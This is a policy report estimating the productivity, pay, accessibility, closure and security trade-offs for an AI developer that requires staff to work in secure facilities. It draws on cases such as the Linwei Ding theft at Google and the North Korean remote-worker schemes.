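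INSA's 25% supplement for SCIF work is only a proposal, so it doesn't show what employers pay. The SCIF manager's struggle to compete with better-paid remote jobs suggests that at least some employers have required people to work in a secure room without paying enough to match the alternatives.

### From $239,000 to an AI researcher's pay

An AI developer's average cost per employee can be far above the pay in any of these studies. Anthropic's is $1.28 million a year. The value of home days could be a constant share of pay or a fixed dollar amount. The job-offer study can't show which is right, because its model uses the logarithm of pay and so assumes a constant share.

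The table applies both rules to the main estimates. It also includes the middle of Sano's range, which measures the pay people actually gave up.

| Estimate | Value at $239,000 | Value at $1.28 million if the share is constant | Share of $1.28 million if the dollar amount is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Sano) | $6,000 | $32,000 | 0.5% |
| 7.0% (all US workers in the survey) | $17,000 | $90,000 | 1.3% |
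| 15.8% (IT workers above $150,000) | $38,000 | $202,000 | 3.0% |
| 25.6% (job offers) | $61,000 | $328,000 | 4.8% |

The survey gives some support to a constant or even rising share, since well-paid IT workers named a larger percentage than other people did. That makes sense if remote work is a luxury that people want more of as they get richer, or if they value an hour of commuting at their hourly pay. However, IT jobs are also easier to do from home, and an income above $150,000 is still far from $1.28 million.

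A constant share gives results that are hard to believe at very high pay. If a hybrid job has two home days a week for 48 weeks a year, 25.6% of $239,000 is about $640 per home day. At $1.28 million it is about $3,400, which is a lot to pay to avoid one commute. Someone that rich can also live near the office or pay for more childcare. In the podcast, Bloom similarly argues that chief executives' drivers and nannies make commuting less painful. The truth is probably somewhere between the two rules. With 15.8% as the starting point, that gives a range of about $40,000 to $200,000 a year for each hybrid employee who loses all their home days.

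This range is the loss to the employee, and the developer may not have to pay all of it. *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality* (2026), a study of German workers, found that high-wage firms provided no worse conditions than others. Staff at a high-wage firm can therefore lose something they value and still be better off than in their next-best job. The developer is likely to have to pay more of the loss if a rival offers the same pay and lets staff work from home some days.

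A general pay rise may also be a poor way to prevent departures. If the hypothetical developer gave a 2.5% rise to its 500 hybrid staff, who are each paid $1.28 million, it would spend an extra $16 million a year. Even if the rise prevented all 18 of the extra departures assumed for a developer that acts alone, it would cost almost $900,000 per departure prevented. Giving the rise only to the people most likely to leave would be cheaper, but once colleagues heard about it, many would have a reason to say they were thinking of leaving too.

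## Counting the daily cost of rooms without phones or personal devices

A ban on phones and the open internet takes time even from staff who already come in every day. In the example below, they lose 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 4%. The minutes are invented figures, and a developer can replace them with its own.

### What stays outside, and why

ODNI's technical specification for SCIFs, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* (2021), sorts devices by what they can do. A microphone can pick up a conversation, a camera can photograph a screen, and a memory chip can carry files out. A radio link can send any of this to someone outside while the device stays in its owner's pocket. Michaels (2020) points out in *Carrying Our Insecurities With Us* that medical implants pose a less obvious risk, because their location data can reveal that the wearer is inside a secure facility.

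| Risk level | Examples | Who may bring one in |
|---|---|---|
| Low: can't record or transmit | Calculator, receive-only pager, receive-only radio | Anyone, if the official who accredits the room agrees |
| Medium: can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable this | Voice-only mobile phone, tablet, device with a microphone | People with approval, after changes that bring the risk down to low |
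| High: records or transmits in ways that are hard or impossible to block | Smartphone, camera, anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | People on official business, with an employer's device and stronger safeguards |

Personal smartphones and smartwatches therefore normally stay outside. The specification doesn't mention headphones, but wireless ones use Bluetooth, so they belong in the high-risk group. Wired headphones without a microphone should be low-risk. GCSB, New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, is stricter about wearable devices. It treats them all as transmitters and doesn't accept switching off their features as a safeguard.

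Anyone permitted to bring in a medium- or high-risk device has to sign an agreement that lets the government seize it for forensic examination without being liable for damage. AI staff may not want to give their employer that right over a personal watch.

Enforcement has tightened. According to Intelligence Community News' *Implications of the SECDEF Memo of June 30, 2023*, the US defence secretary gave SCIF users until the end of September 2023 to certify that they were complying with the device ban. The memo also covered systems that detect wireless signals.

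### One engineer's day

An engineer who does protected work all week would put her phone, watch and earbuds in a locker before entering. Under the SCIF specification, an automated entrance checks two of the following: a badge, a PIN, and a fingerprint or similar feature. It may wrongly refuse at most one authorised person in a thousand. If she enters five times a day, this should happen to her at most about once a year, and most of the time she loses comes from walking.

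At ten, an employee gets an error message from an open-source program. The explanation is on a public website, so she walks to an internet computer down the corridor. An hour later she goes back to change her health insurance, but the insurer's website sends a login code to her phone, which is in her locker. At lunch she collects the phone and finds that her son's school called at 10:40 because he had a fever. In the afternoon she goes out again to check a published paper.

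| Reason | Minutes lost |
|---|---|
| Locker and door in the morning | 3 |
| Looking up the error message | 4 |
| Login that needs the phone | 4 |
| Fetching and returning the phone at lunch | 2 |
| Checking a published paper | 4 |
| Exit check and locker in the evening | 3 |
| Total | 20 |

The table counts only the extra walking and waiting, since reading the web page would have taken as long at her desk. It leaves out her son's wait of nearly two hours and the time she needs to get back into her work after each trip. She could save up her questions and make one trip instead of two, but then the first question would hold up her work for longer. Some people will guess the answer to avoid the trip.

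The draft SL5 standard's two-person rule can spread the loss to colleagues. If two people are in the room and one leaves to look something up, the other has to leave too or find a replacement.

### From minutes to money

The share of working time lost is the minutes lost per day divided by the minutes worked:

20 / 480 = 4.2%

For 1,000 people who spend all week in the room, this loss equals the work of about 42 of them. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million per employee, that is about $53,000 per person each year. This loss is on top of the effect of losing two home days, because the range of −5% to +5% for that effect came from ordinary offices.

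| Minutes lost per day | Share of an eight-hour day | Share of a ten-hour day | Equivalent staff lost per 1,000, eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 21 |
| 20 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 42 |
| 40 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 83 |

File transfers could easily take more time than lockers. If the engineer spends an hour a week transferring files from another network, her average daily loss rises from 20 minutes to 32, or 6.7% of an eight-hour day. If she does protected work only three days a week and works elsewhere on the other two, she loses the original 20 minutes on just those three days, or 2.5% of her working week.

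These figures count every lost minute as lost output, which probably overstates the loss in some cases. A walk to the internet computer may replace a coffee break, and salaried staff may stay 20 minutes later to make up the time, at no extra cost to the developer. A developer could improve the estimate by using door records to count trips and asking a sample of staff what each trip was for.

### Could losing the phone help?

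Some people may concentrate better without a phone. Someone who would otherwise check it ten times a day for two minutes each time gets back 20 minutes, enough to offset the whole loss in the example. The study of IT staff at HCL gives this idea some indirect support, because their output per hour fell when they had less uninterrupted time. But those interruptions were meetings, which are harder to ignore than a phone. Checking a phone while a test is running may also take no time away from work, and a parent who can't be reached may be more distracted than one who can.

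A developer could test whether people concentrate better without their phones before building a secure facility. Half of a team could lock their phones away in their ordinary office for two weeks while the other half keep theirs, and then the groups could swap. Everyone would keep their internet access, so the trial would separate the effect of losing the phone from that of working on an isolated network. The trial would probably be too small to detect a change in output, but activity logs could show whether people worked for longer stretches without a break. Until it has a result, the developer should leave the 20 minutes in the estimate and treat better concentration as a possible benefit of unknown size.

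### Hearing aids, insulin pumps and pacemakers

Leaving a phone in a locker is a nuisance, but some people rely on medical devices they can't leave behind. The US Food and Drug Administration lists over 6,000 types of electronic medical device, according to ATARC's *The Future of Secure Work* (2024), a paper by a working group on secure workplaces. Many of them now contain the radios that SCIF rules are meant to keep out.

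With approval, people may bring pacemakers, hearing aids, insulin pumps and glucose monitors into a US Navy SCIF. The phone that displays the readings is often harder to accommodate. ATARC quotes National Nuclear Security Administration guidance that does not restrict medical devices themselves but bans any mobile device paired with them. Under that guidance, a person with diabetes could wear a glucose sensor inside but might have to go out to the phone locker to read it.

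GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024) explains that the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense given the employer's resources. Private AI developers have a similar duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A company that spends over a million dollars a year per employee would struggle to argue that testing a hearing aid costs too much. It could still argue that the device is a security risk, though less convincingly if intelligence agencies already allow the same model in their facilities.

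GAO found that agencies handled requests differently. One had a list of more than 4,000 approved devices and aids, while another judged each request separately. Officials at seven of the ten agencies said differences between sites caused problems for staff who needed to work or attend meetings elsewhere. At one agency, security staff had found ways to make Bluetooth hearing aids safe enough, then had to start again when manufacturers moved to a newer version of Bluetooth.

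In April 2024, ODNI issued a common procedure, *Electronic Medical Devices*. Agencies have to answer a request to bring in a device within 30 days and approve it for at least a year, unless the person needs it for less time. If they refuse, they must explain why in plain terms and decide any appeal within 15 days. They should also accept each other's approvals where practical. Fitness trackers don't count as medical devices, though an agency can still allow one. The Department of Energy also inspects each medical device before it enters a SCIF, according to its form *900-3 OTS WS* (August 2024).

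Nobody may bring in a new device before it is approved, so an engineer who gets a hearing aid and waits the full 30 days could lose about 21 working days of protected work, or nearly 9% of her year. ODNI tells agencies to speed up urgent cases and try to find a temporary arrangement. An AI developer could avoid most of these delays by testing common devices before the mandate starts.

The medical-device directive was still on ODNI's public list in 2026, after a change of government, but it is unclear who now oversees it. The directive put ODNI's diversity chief in charge of the procedure, and ODNI withdrew its main diversity directive in January 2025, according to FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

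Doors that are hard to open are a simpler problem, since a developer with a new building can fit automatic openers from the start. GAO's auditors visited nine facilities, and all nine had SCIF doors that took more than five pounds of force to open, the limit under federal accessibility standards. At seven, some doors had no automatic opener. As of May 2024, GAO still listed its recommendations on physical access as open.

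Few staff may need these arrangements. GAO cites a national survey in which 4.9% of Americans aged 18 to 34 had a disability. At that rate, a young workforce of 1,000 would include about 50 people with a disability. Only some of them would use an electronic device, although people without a disability may use one too. The total cost should therefore be small, but an employee who is refused permission to bring in a device could lose their job.

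### What the intelligence industry asks for

INSA's 2023 paper has the fullest list of complaints and remedies. It describes device registration as so confusing that some sites give out wrong information about their own rules. Some people turn down visits to other sites because they find the process humiliating. INSA also complains about rules that treat pacemakers the same way as iPhones, and about canteens with short hours and cash-only vending machines, which matter more to people who can't have dinner delivered to their desks.

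Its remedies include soundproof phone booths with open lines, areas inside the building where people can use mobile phones, and internet access at desks or in shared computer rooms. It also proposes cafés at the edge of the building with internet access, and medical-device approvals that every defence and intelligence site would accept. ODNI's 2024 procedure partly addresses the last proposal.

INSA also suggests shared SCIFs that staff from several employers can book, which may be closer to home than a government site. The Pentagon has since begun a similar effort for companies that lack secure space. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs. These could shorten a commute or a wait for space, but people inside them would still have no phones.

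INSA is an industry group, and its paper is an opinion piece without measurements. The contributors include staff of companies such as Maxar and LMI, and INSA wants the government to adjust contracts to cover better pay. INSA doesn't explain how it arrived at its proposed 25% bonus. A 25% bonus on $405,000, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised salary range for a staff software engineer, would be about $101,000, almost twice the value of the lost time in the example. The two figures measure different things, since a bonus would also have to make up for what workers would pay to keep their flexibility.

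### Design choices and their security costs

A developer can recover more than half of the 20 minutes if it accepts some additional risk.

| Change | Minutes saved in the example | Security given up |
|---|---|---|
| Internet computer at each desk, with no link to the protected network | 8 | Staff can type secrets into a website or chatbot |
| Login keys that stay in the room, for use on that computer | 4 | The site has to control small devices that plug into a computer |
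| Copies of public papers and software on the protected network, instead of desk internet | Up to 8 | Each import may bring in malicious code |
| Desk telephone for urgent calls | None, but the school gets through | Staff can pass on secrets by voice, and a faulty phone may pick up talk in the room |

The first two changes would reduce the engineer's loss from 20 minutes to 8, or 1.7% of her day. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on what the room protects. A separate internet computer doesn't make stealing model weights much easier, because the thief would still have to copy a huge file from the isolated network. But a research secret may fit in one sentence, and even an honest search for a technical term could hint at what the team is working on. For a room that protects such secrets, local copies or a shared internet room down the corridor would be safer.

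SCIF rules already allow ordinary telephones under certain conditions. The phone must not transmit sound when nobody is using it, and speakerphones need special permission. A receptionist outside could instead take calls from schools and doctors and pass on the messages, with almost no added security risk. A receive-only pager would do the same job, and the specification classes it as low-risk.

Pagers may not work in newer rooms, though, because radio shielding that keeps signals in also keeps a pager's signal out. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) report in *Leasing SCIF Space* that ODNI changed its standards in 2025 to require this shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors. They expect many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield says that a May 2026 memo dropped the requirement for formal compliance plans, but that sites must still keep up with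 changing security requirements. A developer that copies these standards should decide where its telephone and internet cables will run before building the walls.

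## Planning for days when the site cannot be used

Staff at a secure site lose some minutes on an ordinary day, but all the protected work stops when nobody can enter. This happened to many US government contractors at once in spring 2020. Congress let agencies keep paying for some of the contractors' idle staff, and the records of those payments are the best public evidence of what such a stoppage costs, though they are a poor measure.

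### How Section 3610 worked

Section 3610 of the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of 27 March 2020, let federal agencies reimburse contractors for paid leave given to staff. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2020) sets out the conditions. A closure or other restriction had to have kept the staff out of a government-approved site, and they had to be unable to do their jobs remotely. An agency could pay for an average of up to 40 hours a week, at the lowest billing rate that applied under the contract and normally without profit. The aim was to keep people in a "ready state", which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Implementation of Section 3610* (2020) defines as being able to mobilise and resume work in a timely manner.

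Agencies were free to refuse, and Congress gave them no dedicated money. At one Department of Energy office, the payments came out of existing contracts and displaced the work those contracts were for, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Needed to Recover Funds and Prevent Duplicate Payments* (2026). Congress extended the scheme three times, the last time to September 2021.

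GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that four agencies had identified at least $882.8 million in paid leave over the 14 months to March 2021, including claims they were still assessing.

| Agency | Paid leave under Section 3610 |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | $760.7 million |
| Department of Defense | $73.2 million |
| NASA | At least $47.5 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $1.4 million |

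These amounts depended on the agencies' choices as well as on how many people were idle. The Department of Energy wanted to keep specialists at its national laboratories and nuclear clean-up sites, and it could treat their leave as an ordinary contract cost. The Department of Homeland Security kept its buildings open and found other work for people, such as having cleaners clean more thoroughly.

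The Department of Defense is the clearest case. It estimated that its contractors had incurred $4.25 billion in eligible leave costs by 11 December 2020, or 1.5% of its contract obligations over the same period. The estimate is rough, because the department extrapolated it from figures supplied by its largest contractors. The department repaid less than 2% of those leave costs. Officials told GAO that they couldn't pay more without jeopardising modernisation or readiness, and several large contractors said they wouldn't assemble the paperwork until they knew that money was available.

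Defense later raised the estimate to $7 billion for the period up to September 2021. If both estimates start in late March 2020, the monthly cost was about $500 million at first and under $300 million afterwards. Energy's costs also came early. It had paid nearly $550 million by the end of July 2020, 72% of the total it reported eight months later. Employers presumably needed those first months to set up shifts and find work that people could do at home. A developer that makes these arrangements before a closure could avoid part of the cost.

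### Who the payments covered

The totals cover more than the cost of idle cleared workers. They include payments for people who build or test ships and aircraft, and who couldn't have worked at home under any security rule. The defence auditors also found payments for mechanics, recruiters and clergy. In the largest case they describe, the Army approved $9.2 million for 110 people who couldn't go overseas because of travel restrictions, not because a building had closed.

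GAO also left out the intelligence agencies, where work in secure rooms is most common. The defence auditors covered some contractors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but none of the contracts they examined was classified. The government had also named the defence industry as critical infrastructure, so many of the industry's staff were expected to keep coming in.

Some of the money may not have paid for idle time. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General audited a clean-up office in Ohio and Kentucky that had paid subcontractors about $13 million under Section 3610. It questioned about $2.6 million, mostly because subcontractors had claimed the same hours under a separate pandemic loan scheme. By February 2026 the clean-up office had recovered nothing from the 13 firms with duplicate or undocumented claims. These figures cover only one office, which the auditors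 chose because it looked risky.

By the end of July 2020, Energy had paid nearly $550 million for leave taken by more than 9,000 people, a rough average of $61,000 each. If they were all idle for the 18 weeks since the law passed, that is about $3,400 per person a week. The weekly figure is higher if some went back sooner. Anthropic's average cost is $1.28 million per employee a year, so an idle employee would cost it about $24,600 a week, around seven times as much.

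### What contractors did with their staff

GAO interviewed 15 contractors that had received or requested the money. Twelve said it had a great or moderate effect on their ability to keep staff, especially people with clearances or rare skills. Government contracting officers similarly told the defence auditors that the payments kept people who had already been through a long vetting process from taking other jobs.

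The 15 aren't a representative sample, and a company that has received such a payment has little reason to call it useless. They were also comparing paid leave with furloughs and layoffs. An AI developer would presumably keep paying its researchers through a closure, so the finding is more relevant to the developer's guards, cleaners and contract staff, who may lose their wages when the building shuts.

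Most of the contractors first tried to avoid idle time. Eleven moved people to other contracts or projects, and many introduced shifts or more telework. After that, few employees usually needed paid leave. One company had claims open for three people in January 2021, less than 1% of its workforce. An AI developer has fewer options if all its projects are in the same secure facility, because it can't move people to another project when that facility is unusable.

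During the pandemic, companies with staff in SCIFs had to keep some of those staff working there. In *Negotiating Secure Work During the Pandemic* (2020), an article from AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology, Bellios of Hexagon Federal says his company ran three shifts in its own SCIFs so that people could keep their distance. Judi Dotson of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton says her firm separated classified from unclassified work on a large scale for the first time.

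Bellios also expected a lasting effect on hiring, because his company could now recruit people who didn't want to live in Washington or couldn't afford to. He gave no figures. Wider recruiting helps only with jobs that people can do remotely. For jobs that must be done on site, both executives wanted companies to share SCIFs, as INSA later proposed. Shared SCIFs would also provide spare desks when a site closes.

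### Alternate weeks at the National Reconnaissance Office

The National Reconnaissance Office, the spy-satellite agency, is the best-documented case of a secure workplace that stayed open with fewer people on site. *Evaluation of the National Reconnaissance Office’s COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, covers late February to August 2020. In mid-March the agency split most of its staff into a blue team and a gold team that came in on alternate weeks. One ground station also divided its building into three "neighborhoods" and told people not to cross between them, so that one infection couldn't close the whole site.

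The agency said it met all its data-collection obligations and had no transmission of the virus at work. Its director was less comfortable about "missions or capabilities" due in 12 months. A fairly small crew can run a satellite already in orbit, but building a new one requires engineers. Research at an AI developer is more like building a new satellite, so the agency's success in continuing operations is only mildly reassuring.

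The agency's planning was weaker than its documents suggested. It had published a list of essential functions in September 2019 and an infectious-disease plan that November, but a senior leader said the plan was designed for short responses. Managers disagreed about which work was essential until the leadership sorted it into four tiers, and even then offices applied the tiers differently. Some people came in and had nothing to do, and contractors sometimes found no government staff there to direct them.

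The week at home was often wasted. The agency had no approved way to handle unclassified work outside its buildings and told contractors that it wouldn't change their contracts to allow it. Government staff without official laptops could do little at home beyond training. Some contractors made up the time by working 80 hours in their week on site, because their employers needed the billable hours. The inspectors heard complaints that such schedules were unsustainable, and an engineer probably gets much less done in the 75th hour of a week than in the 35th.

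### How many closed days to expect

A developer can budget for closures by multiplying the chance of each type by the number of working days that would be lost. The chances and durations below are invented. The first row resembles the strike warning that sent Anthropic's San Francisco staff home for two days.

| Event | Chance in any year | Working days lost per person | Expected days lost per year |
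|---|---|---|---|
| Power fault or strike warning | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Fire or flood | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Epidemic, with half the staff on site for six months | 2% | 65 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 2.8 |

A loss of 2.8 days is about 1.1% of a 260-day working year. For 1,000 staff at $1.28 million each, it comes to about $13.8 million a year. The first row probably overstates the damage, since most people can catch up after two days. The epidemic row is the largest and the least certain. Lowering the chance of an epidemic from 2% to 1% would cut the total by almost a quarter.

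This estimate should include only work that staff could otherwise have done from home. If an earthquake cuts power to the whole city, an ordinary software company stops work too, so the on-site mandate adds little to the loss. The developer also shouldn't add idle pay to lost output. It would pay its researchers in any case, so their pay is only a way to value the lost work.

### A two-week closure

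Suppose a fire damages the main secure site and 1,000 people can't enter for 14 days, including ten working days. All their work is protected. A training run is under way in a data centre elsewhere, on chips that cost $2 million a day. The mandate bars anyone outside a secure site from controlling the run, and it fails at the end of the third day.

With no preparation, the developer loses 10,000 working days worth about $4,920 each, or $49 million in total. The chips sit idle for the remaining 11 days, which adds $22 million to the loss.

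In the second version, everyone has a list of useful unprotected tasks, and working from home replaces 20% of normal output. The National Reconnaissance Office aimed for the same share in 2020. In the third, the developer also has a second secure site with 150 desks, so 300 people can work there in two shifts at their normal output, and one of these people restarts the run within a day.

| | No plan | Tasks ready for home | Tasks ready and a second site |
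|---|---|---|---|
| Working days lost | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Value of lost work | $49 million | $39 million | $28 million |
| Cost of idle chips | $22 million | $22 million | $2 million |
| Total | $71 million | $61 million | $30 million |

The list of tasks saves about $10 million and costs almost nothing to prepare. The second site saves about $32 million more in a fire, but with a 5% chance of such a fire each year, that is worth only $1.6 million a year. In the epidemic, the second site would also have to run at half capacity, and the remaining 150 places would save another $1.5 million a year on average. The combined savings of about $3 million a year seem unlikely to cover rent, guards and another isolated network.

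A second site is therefore hard to justify as a spare, but it makes more sense if people work there every day, for instance because they live nearby and would otherwise have quit. Its desks would then be full during the day, but with three shifts it could still take 300 displaced people in the evening and at night. It should be far enough away that the same flood or power cut won't close both sites. It also needs either its own copy of the protected material, which would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from, or a secure link to a copy that is still available after the fire.

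A small control room at another secure location could achieve most of the saving on chips without 150 desks, if its crew can restart runs and watch for intrusions. Under the two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard, round-the-clock cover takes 336 hours of work a week. That requires at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, or twelve to allow for illness. If the run is worth $2 million a day, the crew would quickly pay for itself, and it would also be useful on ordinary nights.

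The example leaves out the cost of finishing a model two weeks late, which could be close to zero or larger than everything in the table, depending on what rivals release in the meantime. The example also treats all 1,000 people as equally useful during a closure, but the developer would choose the 300 whose work matters most.

### Rules to settle in advance

Setting priorities is easier before a fire than after one. A developer could adapt the National Reconnaissance Office's tiers by putting security monitoring first, then training runs in progress, then work on the next release, then everything else. Each tier needs a list of names, and someone has to check periodically that the people on it still do that job.

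Developers should also set pay rules before a closure. NASA's contracts already said what would happen if a hurricane or other emergency closed a facility, and several contractors told GAO that NASA's process for reimbursing them was clearer than the Pentagon's. A developer's contracts with guards, cleaners and outside engineers could state how many hours it will pay for during a closure and for how long.

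The hardest question is whether to relax the on-site mandate in an emergency. The Pentagon loosened its information rules in 2020 to get its telework platform running quickly, and a developer losing millions of dollars a day will feel the same pressure. But if a thief knows that the rules weaken when the building closes, they have a reason to phone in a bomb threat. Any exception should therefore be narrow, such as letting named staff restart a run from its last saved state without letting them read the weights. Even that requires a connection into a network that is supposed to have almost no outside connections, so at the highest security level it is probably better to rely on the crew in a second control room.

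## Judging how much security mandatory presence buys

A developer that keeps requiring on-site work even after a fire needs to know which thefts the rule would prevent. The rule helps most against attackers who can't get into the building and least against staff who already work there.

### Four ways for secrets to leave

Most of a secure site's protection comes from its isolated network. Requiring staff to work on site adds further protection only where guards can search them, a device ban keeps cameras out, or colleagues might notice something odd.

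| Route | Effect of a mandate on theft of model weights | Effect on theft of research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked home device or remote-access software | Closes it, if nobody keeps a remote connection | Closes it for files, but staff may still discuss secrets on a phone at home |
| Person hired under a false identity | Stops anyone who can't turn up in person | Same |
| Screen seen or photographed at home | Almost none | Large reduction |
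| Trusted member of staff | Some reduction | Small reduction, since people remember what they know |

Photographing a screen is an impractical way to steal a model's weights, but it could be enough to steal a research secret, which may fit in one photograph. If a screen shows 1,000 weights at a time, copying a model with a trillion weights would take a billion photographs.

If a developer cuts its remote users from 1,000 to ten, it removes 99% of the home laptops an attacker could hack. But its remote-access server is still on the internet, and an attacker can still try to break into it. To close that route, the developer has to end remote access for everyone, including outside suppliers.

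### What the telework audits found

The Pentagon has strict written rules for remote access, and two audits show how well its staff followed them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021) covered parts of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Defense Logistics Agency. The three armed services had each failed to apply at least one required control. The Army and Air Force hadn't fixed known weaknesses in their remote-access software on time, and the Navy had left unused accounts open for too long. The only finding that involved the logistics agency was about how soon each network ended idle connections, and no rule set a limit for that.

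The auditors also looked at CVR, the temporary version of Teams that staff could use on their own devices. It did not stop them from saving controlled information on those devices, even though a million users exchanged an average of 1.65 million messages a day.

Of 153 teleworkers in the auditors' sample, nine had no approved telework agreement and 15 hadn't completed the required training. Eleven of those 15 worked in one small Army legal office, so weighting each office by its number of teleworkers lowers the untrained share from about 10% to about 2%.

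The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Implement Cybersecurity Protections* (2023) checked six settings at ten components and found that seven missed at least one. Six of the seven had a less serious lapse, missing only the rule to disable accounts after 35 days without use, often because reservists, deployed troops or teachers on summer break would have lost their access. The seventh, a task force under US Southern Command, had let people upload files from personal devices and hadn't scanned its main virtual desktop for malicious software.

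The auditors also checked nine broader controls they considered critical, and nine of the ten components had all of them. The exception was a service provider that runs remote access for several other components. Weaknesses it found in a March 2022 scan were still there in June. An official said it was impractical to fix every weakness on so many machines.

Neither audit reports a theft through these gaps, but the auditors weren't investigating thefts. Redactions in the published versions hide how many weaknesses there were and how serious they were. The 2021 audit does cite official warnings that attackers had entered federal networks through known flaws in remote-access software. But the auditors didn't compare teleworkers with on-site workers. An unused account is a weakness in an office too, although remote access lets a stranger try to log in to it from another country.

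The ten components weren't a representative sample, and AI developers may manage their systems better or worse. For a developer, the audits mainly show that a remote connection needs constant upkeep and that busy administrators neglect some of it. An isolated network needs upkeep too, but an attacker has to get near it to exploit a missed update.

### Remote workers with stolen identities

Remote hiring has let in people whom an ordinary office would probably have kept out. North Korean IT workers posing as US residents got jobs at more than 100 American companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They used the stolen identities of at least 80 people, and the scheme brought in over $5 million. The Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes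 a man who sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who then got jobs at 40 US companies. Some companies may be included in both counts.

Employers sent company laptops to American addresses, where accomplices kept them so that the workers appeared to be in the country. Company-managed laptops did not protect employers against this fraud, and may have made them more confident that the workers were genuine. The Department of Justice reported eight sentences for such accomplices in five months.

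The main aim of the North Korean remote IT worker schemes seems to have been wages, but some workers also stole proprietary data and extorted their employers, according to FBI notices cited in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

A secure-site mandate would stop someone who can't enter the country, but so would requiring every new hire to collect their laptop in person, show identification and come back a few times a year. This risk is a reason to check the hypothetical developer's 100 fully remote staff, but not to take away home days from hybrid staff, who already come in every week. Neither the mandate nor these checks would stop someone from applying under their own name and working for a foreign government.

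### Insiders in secure facilities

Edward Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii before he gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, who shared classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, worked in a secure facility on an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. Chelsea Manning worked in a SCIF in Iraq. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI spied for Moscow for years, as Fuchs and Hall had at Los Alamos.

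These cases show that guards and locked rooms aren't enough, but they don't show that presence is useless. Nearly everyone with access to such material worked on site, so nearly all leakers would have worked on site even if presence prevented many leaks. Suppose 98 of every 100 cleared workers are on site and they account for 95 of every 100 leaks. Off-site workers would still leak at about two and a half times the rate of on-site workers. The cases also leave out people whom searches or watchful colleagues deterred from leaking.

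No well-known study isolates the effect of location on insider theft, and a good one would be hard to do. Employers choose who may work remotely, and they may watch remote staff more closely, which would make thefts by those staff easier to discover. Thefts are also rare. If one on-site worker in 10,000 stole secrets each year and working remotely doubled that rate, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single AI developer will never have that many staff.

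### The Google engineer

The best-documented case at an AI developer is Linwei Ding's. Ding, who wrote software for Google's AI data centres, uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he copied 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, through his company laptop.

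Ding was in China for nearly five of those months, from late October 2022 to late March 2023. Google automatically limited network access for staff in China, and it is unclear how much he uploaded from there. The uploads began five months before he left, so at least some of the theft didn't depend on his being abroad.

He was in China again in December 2023. On three days that month, another employee scanned his badge at his American office to make it look as though he was there. That employee was his former intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google had a system that compared badge scans with the locations of logins, but it discovered the false scans only when it reviewed camera footage at the end of the month.

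Google noticed an upload that Ding made from China on 2 December. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing. It then found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before.

An order to attend five days a week would probably have done little to stop Ding, because he could have used the same laptop and internet connection at his office desk. An isolated network would have blocked uploads to a personal account from both home and the office. A secure entrance that also checks a fingerprint would have made it much harder for a friend to stand in for him. If Google had applied a secure-site mandate to this material, most of the protection would therefore have come from the isolated network.

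A shorter access list might have helped too. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, but the indictment describes access to the trade secrets as restricted to people whose jobs involved them. Ding's job involved them, so a stricter list would have limited what he could take but not stopped him entirely.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). He was sentenced to a day short of a year in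 prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The restitution is less than half the minimum salary Anthropic advertises for a staff software engineer, so a developer shouldn't rely on the courts to deter theft.

### Could a resented mandate backfire?

A mandate might lead some employees to steal who otherwise wouldn't, because people who feel badly treated may become less loyal. There is little direct evidence for or against this. Ding had a job offer and then a start-up of his own, and Snowden objected to the NSA's surveillance, so neither acted mainly because of working conditions.

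It is still possible to work out how much resentment would cancel the benefit. Let *b* be the share of attempted thefts that the mandate blocks and *r* the proportional rise in attempts that it causes. The number of successful thefts falls as long as:

(1 + *r*)(1 − *b*) < 1

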